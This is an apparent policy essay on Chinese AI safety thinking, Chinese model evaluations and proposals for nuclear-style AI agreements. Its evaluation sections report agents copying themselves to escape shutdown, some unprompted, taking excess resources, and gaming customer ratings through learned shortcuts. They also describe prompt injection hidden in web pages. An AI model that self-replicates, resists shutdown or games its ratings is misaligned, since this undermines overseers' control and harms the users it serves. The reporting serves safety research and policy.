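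Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has often complained that safety work lags behind capabilities work. His "AI-45° Law" is that the two should advance equally, so that plotting one against the other gives a line at 45 degrees. The law is hard to apply because safety and capability have no common unit. But unlike Huang's image, it implies that developers should hold back when safety has fallen behind. Zhou's laboratory also does much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities.

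### Private views and public words

In June 2025 Thomas Mahnken, an American defence analyst, told a congressional hearing that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" about AI risks in China. The speeches and articles that Logogram collects show that such a conversation exists, but not how sincere each speaker is.

Political pressure may have distorted Corvino and Li's survey, even though it was anonymous. The students had to give their WeChat IDs to get paid, and some may have chosen answers they thought the authorities would like. This risk was greatest for the questions on regulation and on cooperation with the United States, where the majority agreed with the government. But students could have supported regulation without fearing the authorities, since 82 percent of American adults also supported government regulation of AI in a 2022 poll.

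Sceptics who speak under their own names may now be the ones under pressure, because anyone who called a loss of control over AI imaginary would be contradicting Xi's July 2026 speech. If sceptics have gone quiet since then, that is poor evidence that they have changed their minds.

Private conversations could help outsiders tell whether Chinese researchers are speaking from conviction or caution, but Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer opportunities to meet. She wants venues, online or in third countries, where experts can disagree openly without risking political or regulatory trouble for themselves or their employers, or difficulty travelling afterwards.

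Translation also adds errors. Corvino and Li could not translate "transformative AI" literally and used the Chinese term for "frontier AI", which can describe a product already on sale. Zhang Bo has warned of catastrophic consequences if AI develops *zhuguan yishi*, literally "subjective consciousness". English readers may take this to mean machines with feelings. Logogram thinks Zhang probably means a system that has lasting goals, understands its own situation and can plan, in which case his warning does not depend on machines becoming conscious.

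## 2024 to 2026: Chinese safety tests and state policy

The scientists who agreed on the Beijing red lines in March 2024 asked researchers to turn them into measurable tests. Chinese laboratories have since published several such tests, and the government has named some of the same dangers in its documents.

### Self-replication at Fudan University

In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, could already replicate themselves. Each model operated through an agent program that let it run commands on a computer, and the researchers told it to replicate itself. A trial succeeded if a working copy ended up running independently of the original. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine, and neither ever refused. In one failed trial, a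 system shut down its own model after identifying a possible conflict between two programs.

OpenAI and Google had rated their own models as low-risk for self-replication. The Fudan team replied that weaker models could already replicate themselves. It also warned that AI systems might one day take over more devices and collude against people, though its twenty trials did not test this.

In March 2025 the team published a larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), which tested 32 models on a harder task. The copy now had to run in a separate container, a sealed-off part of a computer that behaves like a separate machine. The system had to work out and carry out the steps itself: getting access with a passkey from the researchers, transferring its files, installing the model and starting the agent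 program. The researchers had deliberately left some necessary software off the list they supplied.

Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the best two succeeded in seven. One model that succeeded in three trials was small enough to run on a personal computer, with about 14 billion parameters (the numbers that store what a model has learned). More capable models generally did better, with a correlation of 0.69 between a model's success rate and its score on a general benchmark, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

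In their main trials, Pan and colleagues tested only the skills a system would need to escape control. They gave the system the goal by telling it to replicate, and the opportunity by giving it a passkey and powerful chips that nobody was guarding. Outside the laboratory, a system would have to find a machine with such chips, get into it and keep its owner from noticing.

The team also ran trials in which a system came across signs that people meant to shut it down while it was working on an unrelated task. In some trials it copied itself without being told to. This is closer to a real loss of control, but the researchers staged the situation, so the trials show only that such behaviour is possible, not how common it is. Evidence from Britain suggests it is rare. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), success on the UK AI Security Institute's self-replication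 tests rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025, yet the institute saw no model attempt it spontaneously. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore calls the assessment of loss-of-control risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

The Fudan studies covered only open-weight models. A copy of a closed model would still depend on its developer's servers, so the developer could switch it off. The results therefore matter most for companies that release their models openly.

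### Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluations

The Shanghai AI Laboratory tests models for a wider range of dangers. With Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, it has defined its own red lines and added yellow lines, early warnings that call for stronger safeguards. The lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) covered seven areas and found no model over a red line. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, had crossed the yellow line for self-replication or deception, but no model had crossed it for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research.

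*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) updated five of the areas. It covered 13 recent models, eight Chinese and five American, but its new self-replication test used 21 older model versions.

In this test the researchers told the agent to keep an online service available while an automated process kept removing the running copies. They did not tell it to copy itself. Eighteen of the 21 versions launched a new copy in at least some trials. Only seven completed the whole task, which required the agent to set up a separate service that the process would not touch. A version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with a 70 percent success rate. A typical failure was to keep adding copies where the process was removing them.

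Liu and colleagues describe the removals as an existential threat to the agent and its response as an escape. But a human administrator with the same instructions would also have started a new copy, so the test doesn't show that any model wanted to survive. More worryingly, many agents used more resources than the job needed. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, exceeded three copies in 90 percent of trials. An agent that takes too many resources for a harmless purpose could cause damage even without a conflict over control.

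Two other experiments examined how agents change after release. In the first, agents kept a memory of their past work and learned shortcuts that earned good ratings at the customer's expense. When the researchers added a safety reminder, GPT-5.2 went from taking the shortcuts every time to never taking them in a sales setting, but it still took them every time in customer service. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took none in any of the four settings, with or without the reminder.

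The second experiment had a more reassuring result. Agents spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite their own standing instructions. The researchers gave one agent's rewritten instructions to four models and attacked them with commands hidden in web pages. All four resisted better than before, and the success rate of attacks on the weakest model fell from 53 to 33 percent. But an unusual number of Moltbook posts were about security, so agents on another forum might learn less secure behaviour.

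Liu and colleagues conclude that current risks are manageable, but acknowledge that a determined attacker might elicit more capability from a model than their tests did. Their conclusion covers models available by 31 January 2026, months before AI agents broke into several organisations that summer.

### ForesightSafety Bench and its 94 classes of risk

Zeng Yi's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance published the broadest of the Chinese tests, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), also in February 2026. It divides AI risks into 94 classes, from leaks of private data to robots that block emergency exits. Seven concern catastrophic and existential risks, including loss of control, self-replication and help with weapons of mass destruction.

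For these seven classes the researchers put written scenarios to 22 models, and another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer was unsafe. The average share of unsafe answers ran from 12 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 68 percent for ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8. Newer models were usually safer than older ones from the same company, but ByteDance's were not:

| Company | Older model | Unsafe answers | Newer model | Unsafe answers |
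|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 61% | GPT-5.2 | 15% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 28% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 35% | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | 52% | Kimi K2.5 | 27% |
| ByteDance | Doubao Seed 1.6 | 65% | Doubao Seed 1.8 | 68% |

The averages combine classes with very different results. On loss of control and power seeking, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 gave no unsafe answers, while 97 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers were unsafe. The most widespread weakness was what Tong and colleagues call loss of human agency, where a model encourages people to rely on it until they stop judging for themselves. In this class, 17 of the 22 models gave unsafe answers more than 80 percent of the time.

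The main objection is that the researchers scored only the models' written answers. A model can describe the right choice in a written scenario and make a different one as an agent with real tools. The researchers also used few scenarios, probably about 30 for self-replication, since most of those scores are multiples of 3.33 percent. The ranking depends heavily on the subject, too. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the safest model on catastrophic risks but the least safe of the 22 when planning a robot's actions, where it went along with 69 percent of dangerous instructions.

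### Concordia AI and the companies' promises

Concordia AI runs a public platform that tracks risk over time in models from Chinese and foreign companies. It covers four areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. The platform scores each model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards separately, then combines the two scores into a risk index. The index makes models easy to compare, but it can rise either because a new model is more capable or because its developer protected it less well, and these causes call for different remedies. Like the other tests, the index measures performance on set tasks, not actual harm.

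In November 2026 Concordia and the developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, proposed rules for open-weight models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a company cannot monitor such a model after release or make users install a fix. They therefore want developers to act on warning signs at a lower level of capability than for a closed model.

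Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that releasing a model openly increases this risk. They say they will add it if new evidence supports doing so. The Fudan studies give some reason to doubt their claim, because a downloaded model can copy all of itself, whereas a closed model would first have to steal its own files from its maker.

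Chinese companies have also made voluntary safety commitments. In May 2024, Zhipu joined leading American developers in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Signatories promised to define what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a separate set of commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. Their promises included having safety teams and testing models before release. Companies face no penalty for breaking either set of commitments.

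### CnAISDA and the powers it lacks

Britain and the United States created the first government AI safety institutes around the time of Britain's November 2023 summit, and other countries followed. China had no single body that these institutes could talk to. According to Singer and colleagues, a group of Chinese experts with contacts abroad spent the following year designing one that would also be acceptable at home. They launched CnAISDA in February 2025 alongside an AI summit in Paris. Its Chinese name uses the term "research network" and puts "development" before "safety", while its English name uses "association" and puts safety first.

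CnAISDA is more accurately called a network. It brings together existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research units of the industry ministry, so the government did not have to choose one of them as the national leader. Its most prominent figures are Fu Ying, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, and its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

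As of mid-2025, CnAISDA mainly represented China abroad and advised the government. It did not test models itself, though several of its members did, and it could not order a company to delay a release or hand over information. Its leaders credibly claimed government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish the exact relationship. They think the government backed CnAISDA mostly to gain a place in international discussions, and less out of fear of a catastrophe.

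A foreign institute that reaches an understanding with CnAISDA therefore has a promise from respected scientists, but no assurance that Chinese developers will abide by the understanding.

### Three versions of the state's framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the closest thing to a general statement of Chinese policy on AI risks. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published version 1.0 in September 2024. This framework is separate from the one that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia wrote, although both have a version 2.0.

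Version 1.0 lists loss of control as a future danger, in which AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans. The same long list includes biased data, faulty chips and misleading content.

Version 2.0, from September 2025, makes preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles and describes the danger as a threat to human survival and development. In the 2024 version, loss of control was a possibility mentioned at the end of a list.

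The authorities released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. The next day, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said it updates the classification of risks and makes recommendations on technical safeguards and governance, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). He also called for prompt safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control". He was answering questions about warnings from American AI researchers, one of whom had just left Anthropic.

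None of this is legally binding, and a developer that ignores the framework's advice on loss of control commits no offence. China's binding rules on AI mostly concern other matters, such as what a chatbot may tell the public. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law commits the state to stronger monitoring of AI risks but does not limit how capable a model may be. The framework's recommendations can still become requirements later, because TC260 also writes the technical standards that Chinese companies follow.

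### From the 2023 Initiative to Xi's speech

China has presented its policy abroad in a series of proposals. In the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the foreign ministry supported talks within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. The ministry also objected to exclusive groups of countries and to barriers that keep others from the technology, plainly complaints about the United States. The Initiative contains no thresholds or means of verification.

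The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 called for "a widely recognized safety governance framework". Premier Li Qiang presented it at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China has since launched there. Li stressed that China would share its AI with other countries, especially developing ones, and wanted governments to agree on common rules soon. His proposal for WAICO did not include inspecting laboratories or limiting what they build, a major difference from the IAEA.

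Xi Jinping gave the keynote speech at the same conference on 17 July 2026. In a passage that MIRI quotes, he said that AI was advancing "at a staggering speed" and that countries must keep refining their measures to prevent a loss of control. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI always under human control. He had asked for nearly the same measures at a Politburo study session in April 2025. The explicit warning about loss of control mattered more than the measures he proposed, because officials and state researchers can now cite the country's leader when they raise the subject.

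Before the 2025 conference, Singer and colleagues had proposed judging CnAISDA's influence by how seriously top leaders took the safety of the most advanced AI and whether concrete commitments followed. By July 2026 the leaders were taking it seriously but had not committed China to any limit on its own developers.

### How much came from the researchers

The strongest sign of influence is that version 1.0 lists self-replication and power seeking among the dangers of AI. Both had appeared six months earlier in the Beijing red lines, which the signatories had presented to senior Chinese officials. The first Fudan study came out three months after version 1.0, so the Fudan studies cannot be the source of the wording. The Beijing red lines may not be the source either, because American companies had been testing for self-replication since 2023 and the drafters at TC260 could have taken the idea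 from them.

Researchers who had spent years warning about catastrophic risks designed CnAISDA and now lead it, so their influence there is easier to trace. Singer and colleagues also took a speech by Xi in the spring of 2025 as a sign that the group might be influencing the leadership. But Xi would have had his own reasons for what he said. The party dislikes anything it cannot control, and the State Council was already asking for "controllable" AI in 2017. Warning about loss of control also lets China present itself as the responsible power when an American president dismisses such fears as a scam, as happened in September 2026.

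The researchers' more demanding proposals are a better test of their influence than the phrases the state has adopted, because a government can adopt a phrase for many reasons but has little reason to accept a burden unless someone has persuaded it. Chinese signatories of the joint statements have called for safety cases and a minimum share of research budgets for safety, and some have called for a ban on superintelligence, but China has made none of these binding. The researchers appear to have helped put loss of control over AI on the state's agenda without yet changing what Chinese companies may build.

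The researchers are more cautious when they write with industry. Zeng co-led *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report published in November by the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation. Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin contributed to it, as did staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. The contributors want developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release, set thresholds in advance and keep the means to shut a system down. But they name crime, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns. They say the conditions that could trigger catastrophic and existential risks remain "insufficiently understood", and they do not discuss military AI.

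## 2023 to 2026: proposals for an AI agreement on the nuclear model

An agreement to limit AI has to specify what it limits, who joins, who inspects, what happens after a breach and when the limits end. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and AI companies, most of them Western, have proposed several sets of terms. Chinese scholars have mostly proposed smaller steps that would make an accidental war less likely but let China and the United States keep building more capable systems.

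### An IAEA for AI

In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI called for an international authority on superintelligence, modelled on the IAEA. It would cover projects above a certain level of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, demand audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict the release of a model. The proposal is very short and does not specify members, penalties or an end date. According to Hatz, it is one of many plans that adapt nuclear institutions to AI.

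The IAEA's rules would not fill these gaps. Under them, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states open to inspectors only the civilian plants they choose. An exact copy for AI, with the United States and China as the recognised powers, would exempt the two countries that matter most from compulsory inspection. When a country breaks its safeguards agreement, the agency's board reports it to the UN Security Council, where Washington and Beijing can each veto a penalty. To restrain either country, an AI authority would need powers that the IAEA has never had.

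The IAEA also offers its members something in return, and China joined because it wanted foreign reactors. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), which Hatz reviews, proposes a similar bargain for AI. Members would regulate the most advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together keep advanced chips and other essential inputs from countries that stay out. That restriction would give countries a reason to join. But Hatz warns that a club of advanced states could deepen the division between countries with the technology and those without it, an old complaint about the NPT.

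### A treaty with a trigger

In May 2025, an opinion article in the South China Morning Post urged Xi and Trump to sign a conditional AI treaty. The treaty would ban the development of unsafe AI, but it would affect developers only when their models were nearly able to cause a global threat, such as a loss of control. A worldwide network of AI safety institutes would judge which models were safe. China would have to join the network, which did not include it at the time. Governments would use their control of compute to make developers cooperate with the institutes.

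This design is attractive because people who expect AGI in two years can sign the same text as people who expect it in twenty. The first group would get protection in time, without the second having to give anything up until then. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, has suggested a related idea for military AI, in which countries would agree not to cross critical technical thresholds defined by scientists. He wants the United States and China to discuss it, according to the South China Morning Post, though he thinks a global convention on military AI is unrealistic for now.

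The trigger is also the proposal's weak point. If the American institute judged a Chinese model too dangerous and the Chinese institute disagreed, the article provides no procedure for settling the dispute. A model that behaves well only during tests might never set off the trigger. A halt would also come at the worst time for the leading country, just as its newest model promised the greatest advantage. The article does not explain how a halt would end.

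### Caps on training compute

Other designs limit something that inspectors can count, which avoids arguments about danger. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop anyone from training a model with more than a set amount of compute. It cites two limits that regulators might use, 10²⁵ operations for a whole training run and 10²⁰ operations per second for the capacity of a computing cluster. A cluster of that capacity, working at full speed, would reach the training limit in about 28 hours.

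Regulators would therefore have little time to stop a forbidden run once it had begun, so Al Ramiah and colleagues want chips that enforce the limit themselves, records of each chip's path from factory to user, and controls on who may make and buy chips. Regulators who found a breach could seize chips and fine data centres.

MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025, whose lead author is Aaron Scher, is stricter. It aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence before people know how to do so safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. People could keep using today's models, but the agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those above 10²². By outside estimates, OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4 in 2022, twenty times the proposed limit.

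The draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make breaches harder to detect. The ban makes sense because better methods let developers do more with the same compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, then after two years a laboratory could stay under the cap and build a system that would once have needed eight times as much compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have a panel of experts lower the cap whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute.

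A research ban would be much harder to accept than a compute cap, because it restricts what scientists may study and publish, whereas a cap affects the owners of large data centres. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which is also the aim of MIRI's draft. But the call mentions neither a compute cap nor a research ban, so their signatures do not show that they would accept either.

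### How the limits would end

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at how eight earlier agreements end, including START I, the ABM Treaty, the NPT and the Paris climate agreement. None of them sets conditions for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mainly cover a single state that wants to leave. This gap matters more for AI than for missiles, because people hope to resume AI development once it is safe.

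Finke assumes a training cap like MIRI's, with the NATO countries and China as members. Some states with a modest ability to build advanced AI might stay outside. Other researchers have imagined a system in which members hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any member could withhold its key to stop another from cheating. Finke assumes no such system exists yet. Members might respond to a breach with sanctions or a complaint to the Security Council, but the main penalty would be a damaged reputation, which a government might well accept if it thought it was about to gain a decisive advantage.

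Finke judges the possible conditions for raising the cap by whether they track the real danger, leave states free to change their minds, are easy to check and have worked before. These criteria conflict. A fixed date is easy to check, but the danger may be no smaller when it arrives, and companies could spend the waiting time preparing to race. An expert council could judge the danger directly, as under MIRI's draft, which requires an "established consensus" that methods for aligning superintelligence work. But governments may weigh the risks differently from the experts, and companies with money at stake would try to meet the formal condition whether or not their systems were safe.

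Finke proposes an initial fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for resuming development. During that period, a member could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose this figure because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months. If an outsider started building one to overtake the members, a member that gave notice at once would be free of the cap by the time the data centre was ready.

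The same clause could end the agreement. If Washington gave notice of withdrawal, Beijing would have strong reason to do the same, and after four months both would be free to resume the race.

The same cap would also affect the two countries unequally. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a common cap would let China catch up and the United States would lose its lead. A cap that preserved the lead would face the objection that Soviet leaders had to the Baruch Plan. Some Americans still want unequal terms. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has suggested "some constraints on China's development of AI" and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* replies that the current talks between the two governments are not an arms control negotiation and should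 not aim for such limits.

### Sabotage instead of a treaty

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published a strategy with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Unlike the other proposals, it relies on threats rather than signed agreements. They call the central idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after a first strike.

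Under MAIM, a state that saw a rival trying to dominate the world through superintelligence would sabotage the project. It might begin with a covert cyberattack to ruin a training run and could go as far as bombing a data centre. Each state would know that its rivals could do this, so none would try to gain such dominance. States would not have to join anything, they would rely on spies instead of inspectors, and the arrangement would last as long as the data centres stayed vulnerable.

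The comparison with nuclear deterrence fails because the timing differs. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. A state that relied on MAIM would have to strike first, based on intelligence reports about a computer program that had not yet harmed anyone. It could start a war over a false report, or act too late because it waited to be sure. The article in the South China Morning Post calls the result a "profoundly uneasy balance" that could turn into a hot war, and gives this as a reason to negotiate a treaty.

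Hatz groups MAIM with a proposal by Baum and colleagues because both rely on deterrence. But Baum and colleagues want states to threaten retaliation against anyone who attacks essential AI infrastructure, which works against MAIM's threat of sabotage. If a country's enemies fear its retaliation, it has less to fear from their sabotage and can build more freely.

MAIM addresses a weakness in Finke's treaty, which has little to deter a determined cheat. Governments would still be able to sabotage each other's data centres after signing a treaty, so the treaty and the threat of sabotage could coexist.

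### Chinese views of binding limits

Xue Lan wrote in the *Guangming Daily* in October 2026 that no existing international mechanism has produced satisfactory results, because none has both included every country and had effective rules. He would leave technical standards and the mutual recognition of safety tests mainly to standards bodies and research institutes, and the most sensitive issues to talks between the great powers or among a few countries. His plan therefore leaves room for a negotiation like the one between two governments that produced SALT I. A conditional treaty would also need mutual recognition of tests, since institutes in rival countries would have to trust each other's results.

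In November 2026 an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It said that AI might develop goals people did not intend and could even threaten human survival. Few Western supporters of a treaty would put the danger more strongly. But the article recommends a gradual, flexible, multi-level framework, and blames "individual countries" for export controls and exclusive clubs. A design like Chips for Peace would probably face the same criticism.

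Sun, a scholar quoted by Fudan University, prefers "tiered, verifiable, and implementable safety guardrails" on lethal autonomous weapons to an abstract call for a total ban. Sun's first priority is a minimum consensus on human control of the most dangerous weapons. Sun's argument concerns weapons that armies already want to use, so it does not rule out a ban on superintelligence, which nobody has built.

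### Jiang Tianjiao and Melanie Sisson on military AI

Jiang and Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, wrote paired proposals in September 2026 for Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both take part in the track 2 dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua, which had held 14 meetings by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS.

US and Chinese security experts worry that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a cyber operation, and that the country under attack would have minutes to decide whether its rival ordered it. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* sets out what each of them recommends.

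Sisson proposes that only people have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. If both countries kept the rule, an attack that nobody had ordered would be less likely. A commander could still order an attack, and the victim might still be unable to tell who was behind it.

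Jiang wants explicit red lines that bar AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He also wants protections around energy, finance and healthcare. *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, his policy brief of May 2026, went further. It recommends that the two countries explore a promise not to attack AI inside each other's nuclear command systems, whoever gives the order. It also suggests a ban on unmanned platforms that carry nuclear weapons, technical fail-safes in case human control is not enough, and joint work on popular culture about AI and nuclear war.

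Jiang's other main demand is a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that they left open how much AI either country could use in the systems that inform the decision. If an AI program interprets radar data, reports an attack and recommends a response, and a president approves it four minutes later, one government could call this human control and the other could disagree. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds that states have no shared understanding of the term, which holds back work on common rules. So far the experts in the track 2 dialogue have compared definitions without merging them. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* gives the American team's definitions,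 and the Chinese team wrote a separate glossary.

Finally, Jiang wants a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack. A government could use the hotline to explain that an operation was accidental or unauthorised, or to say that it was still investigating.

A hotline works only if someone answers, and in February 2023 Chinese officials refused to take American calls after a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which can take days. A fast exchange between AI systems might be over in minutes, so the officers at the Chinese end would need permission in advance to answer and share basic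 facts.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren draw on a different model, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, a counterpart to the US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Under it, American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety. Godek and Elmgren conclude that such talks can last if they are regular, stay on a narrow subject and are useful to both sides. But China called off the meetings in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and did not resume them until 2024.

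### Xiao Qian's contact points and Liao Fan's UN-centred rules

In her August 2026 article in *Foreign Policy*, Xiao Qian suggests that it may be more practical to start with something smaller than a hotline. The relevant agencies in each country would name emergency contact points for AI, which could grow into a crisis channel as trust improves. She notes that the people who understand advanced AI mostly work in companies and universities, while the people who can act in a crisis work in government. A contact point would have to bring them together quickly.

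Xiao also wants the two governments to explore voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyber activities that both consider unacceptable, and to agree on which kinds of infrastructure deserve protection. A joint technical group would meet regularly to compare methods of testing models and reporting accidents. She expects child protection to be one of the least sensitive subjects. These proposals would not prevent laboratories in either country from training larger models.

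Her term "negative list" also avoids a possible confusion, since two delegations could agree on the need for "red lines" and mean nearly opposite things. In an earlier reply to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao asked the two countries to recognise each other's "red lines" for national security, meaning subjects on which a country will not cooperate. Jiang uses the phrase for acts that both countries forbid.

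Liao Fan directs the Institute of World Economics and Politics at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. In an article in the *Guangming Daily* on 9 September 2026, he distinguishes faults inside AI systems from dangers that spread outwards, such as terrorists and criminal gangs using open-source models to mount cyberattacks or make dangerous materials. Much of the article is about inequality, and he accuses a few developed countries of blocking others' access to algorithms, computing power and data.

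Liao wants rules centred on the United Nations, according to ChinaTechNews' *Treat AI Like Nukes* (2026). He suggests that countries explore mechanisms inspired by nuclear non-proliferation to monitor AI misuse and share information about it. He also asks China and the United States to set clear red lines and keep communication open. The headline presents one scholar's suggestion as a demand by Beijing for UN controls.

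A Chinese scholar's interest in non-proliferation is striking, since China long rejected the NPT as discriminatory. Liao's version targets terrorists and criminals, so it avoids the NPT's division between states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not. But it would still be hard to reconcile with his complaint about monopolies. The surest way to keep a dangerous model from terrorists is to restrict who can download it, and this would also keep it from universities in poor countries.

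Most of these proposals are closer to the hotline of 1963 or the Incidents at Sea Agreement than to a limit on weapons:

| Proposal | Closest nuclear-era precedent | Limits what a state may build? |
|---|---|---|
| Military hotline for AI incidents (Jiang) | Hotline, 1963 | No |
| Emergency contact points (Xiao) | Hotline, 1963 | No |
| Only people may start AI-enabled cyberattacks on vital systems (Sisson) | Incidents at Sea, 1972 | No |
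| Voluntary negative lists of cyber activities (Xiao) | Incidents at Sea, 1972 | No |
| No attacks on AI in nuclear command systems (Jiang) | SALT rule against interfering with satellites | No |
| Sharing information on AI misuse (Liao) | NPT and IAEA | No |
| No nuclear weapons on unmanned platforms (Jiang) | INF ban on a class of missiles | Yes |

Even the exception would require little change from the two countries, since neither has announced a nuclear-armed drone. Russia has been developing an underwater one but would not be a party to the agreement.

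Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, also classes the AI incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 as confidence-building, because it has no means of verification or enforcement and would leave the balance of AI power as it is. When the proposals by Jiang and Sisson appeared, neither government had publicly endorsed them. But China already treats AI partly as a matter of arms control. The foreign ministry's arms control department handles AI, and a government white paper on arms control in November 2025 included a chapter on space, cyberspace and AI.

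### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Nuclear arms control is itself in poor condition. The 2026 review conference of the NPT ended without an agreed document, a few months after New START expired. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) doubts that governments can rebuild the old treaty system now that there are three leading nuclear powers instead of two. It considers agreements on AI in nuclear systems, the subject Jiang and Sisson chose, more promising.

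Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and concluded that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because the failures show which parts of nuclear arms control not to copy. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, lists several differences between AI and nuclear technology in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). He argues that there is a fairly clear line between peaceful nuclear power and nuclear weapons, whereas the same AI model can advance science and help to kill people.

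The line between civilian and military nuclear technology is less clear than he suggests, since the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But inspectors can measure how enriched the uranium is. Most reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while a weapon usually needs about 90 percent. No comparable measurement separates a safe AI model from a dangerous one, so a cap on compute would block some useful systems along with the harmful ones. SALT I, by contrast, froze missile launchers, which had no civilian use, so it did not harm the American or Soviet economy.

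Private companies build most advanced AI, whereas the American and Soviet governments ordered every nuclear missile. Sullivan expects this to bring many more parties into any negotiation. Each government would have to bind its companies by domestic law, and the companies would lobby over every threshold. This difference is serious but does not rule out a treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which Al Ramiah and colleagues use as a model, international inspectors visit privately owned chemical plants.

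Copying is a deeper problem. A *Foreign Affairs* essay, summarised by the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg, contrasts bomb material, which inspectors can track, with AI models, which people can copy, transfer and adapt. A thief can copy a model's weights, or parameters, without leaving the shortfall that stolen plutonium would. No country could prove that it had deleted the last copy of a model, so an AI treaty could not repeat the INF Treaty's destruction of a whole class of weapons. It would have to stop dangerous models before anyone trained them. The strictest designs therefore concentrate on chips and data centres, which can't be copied the way files can.

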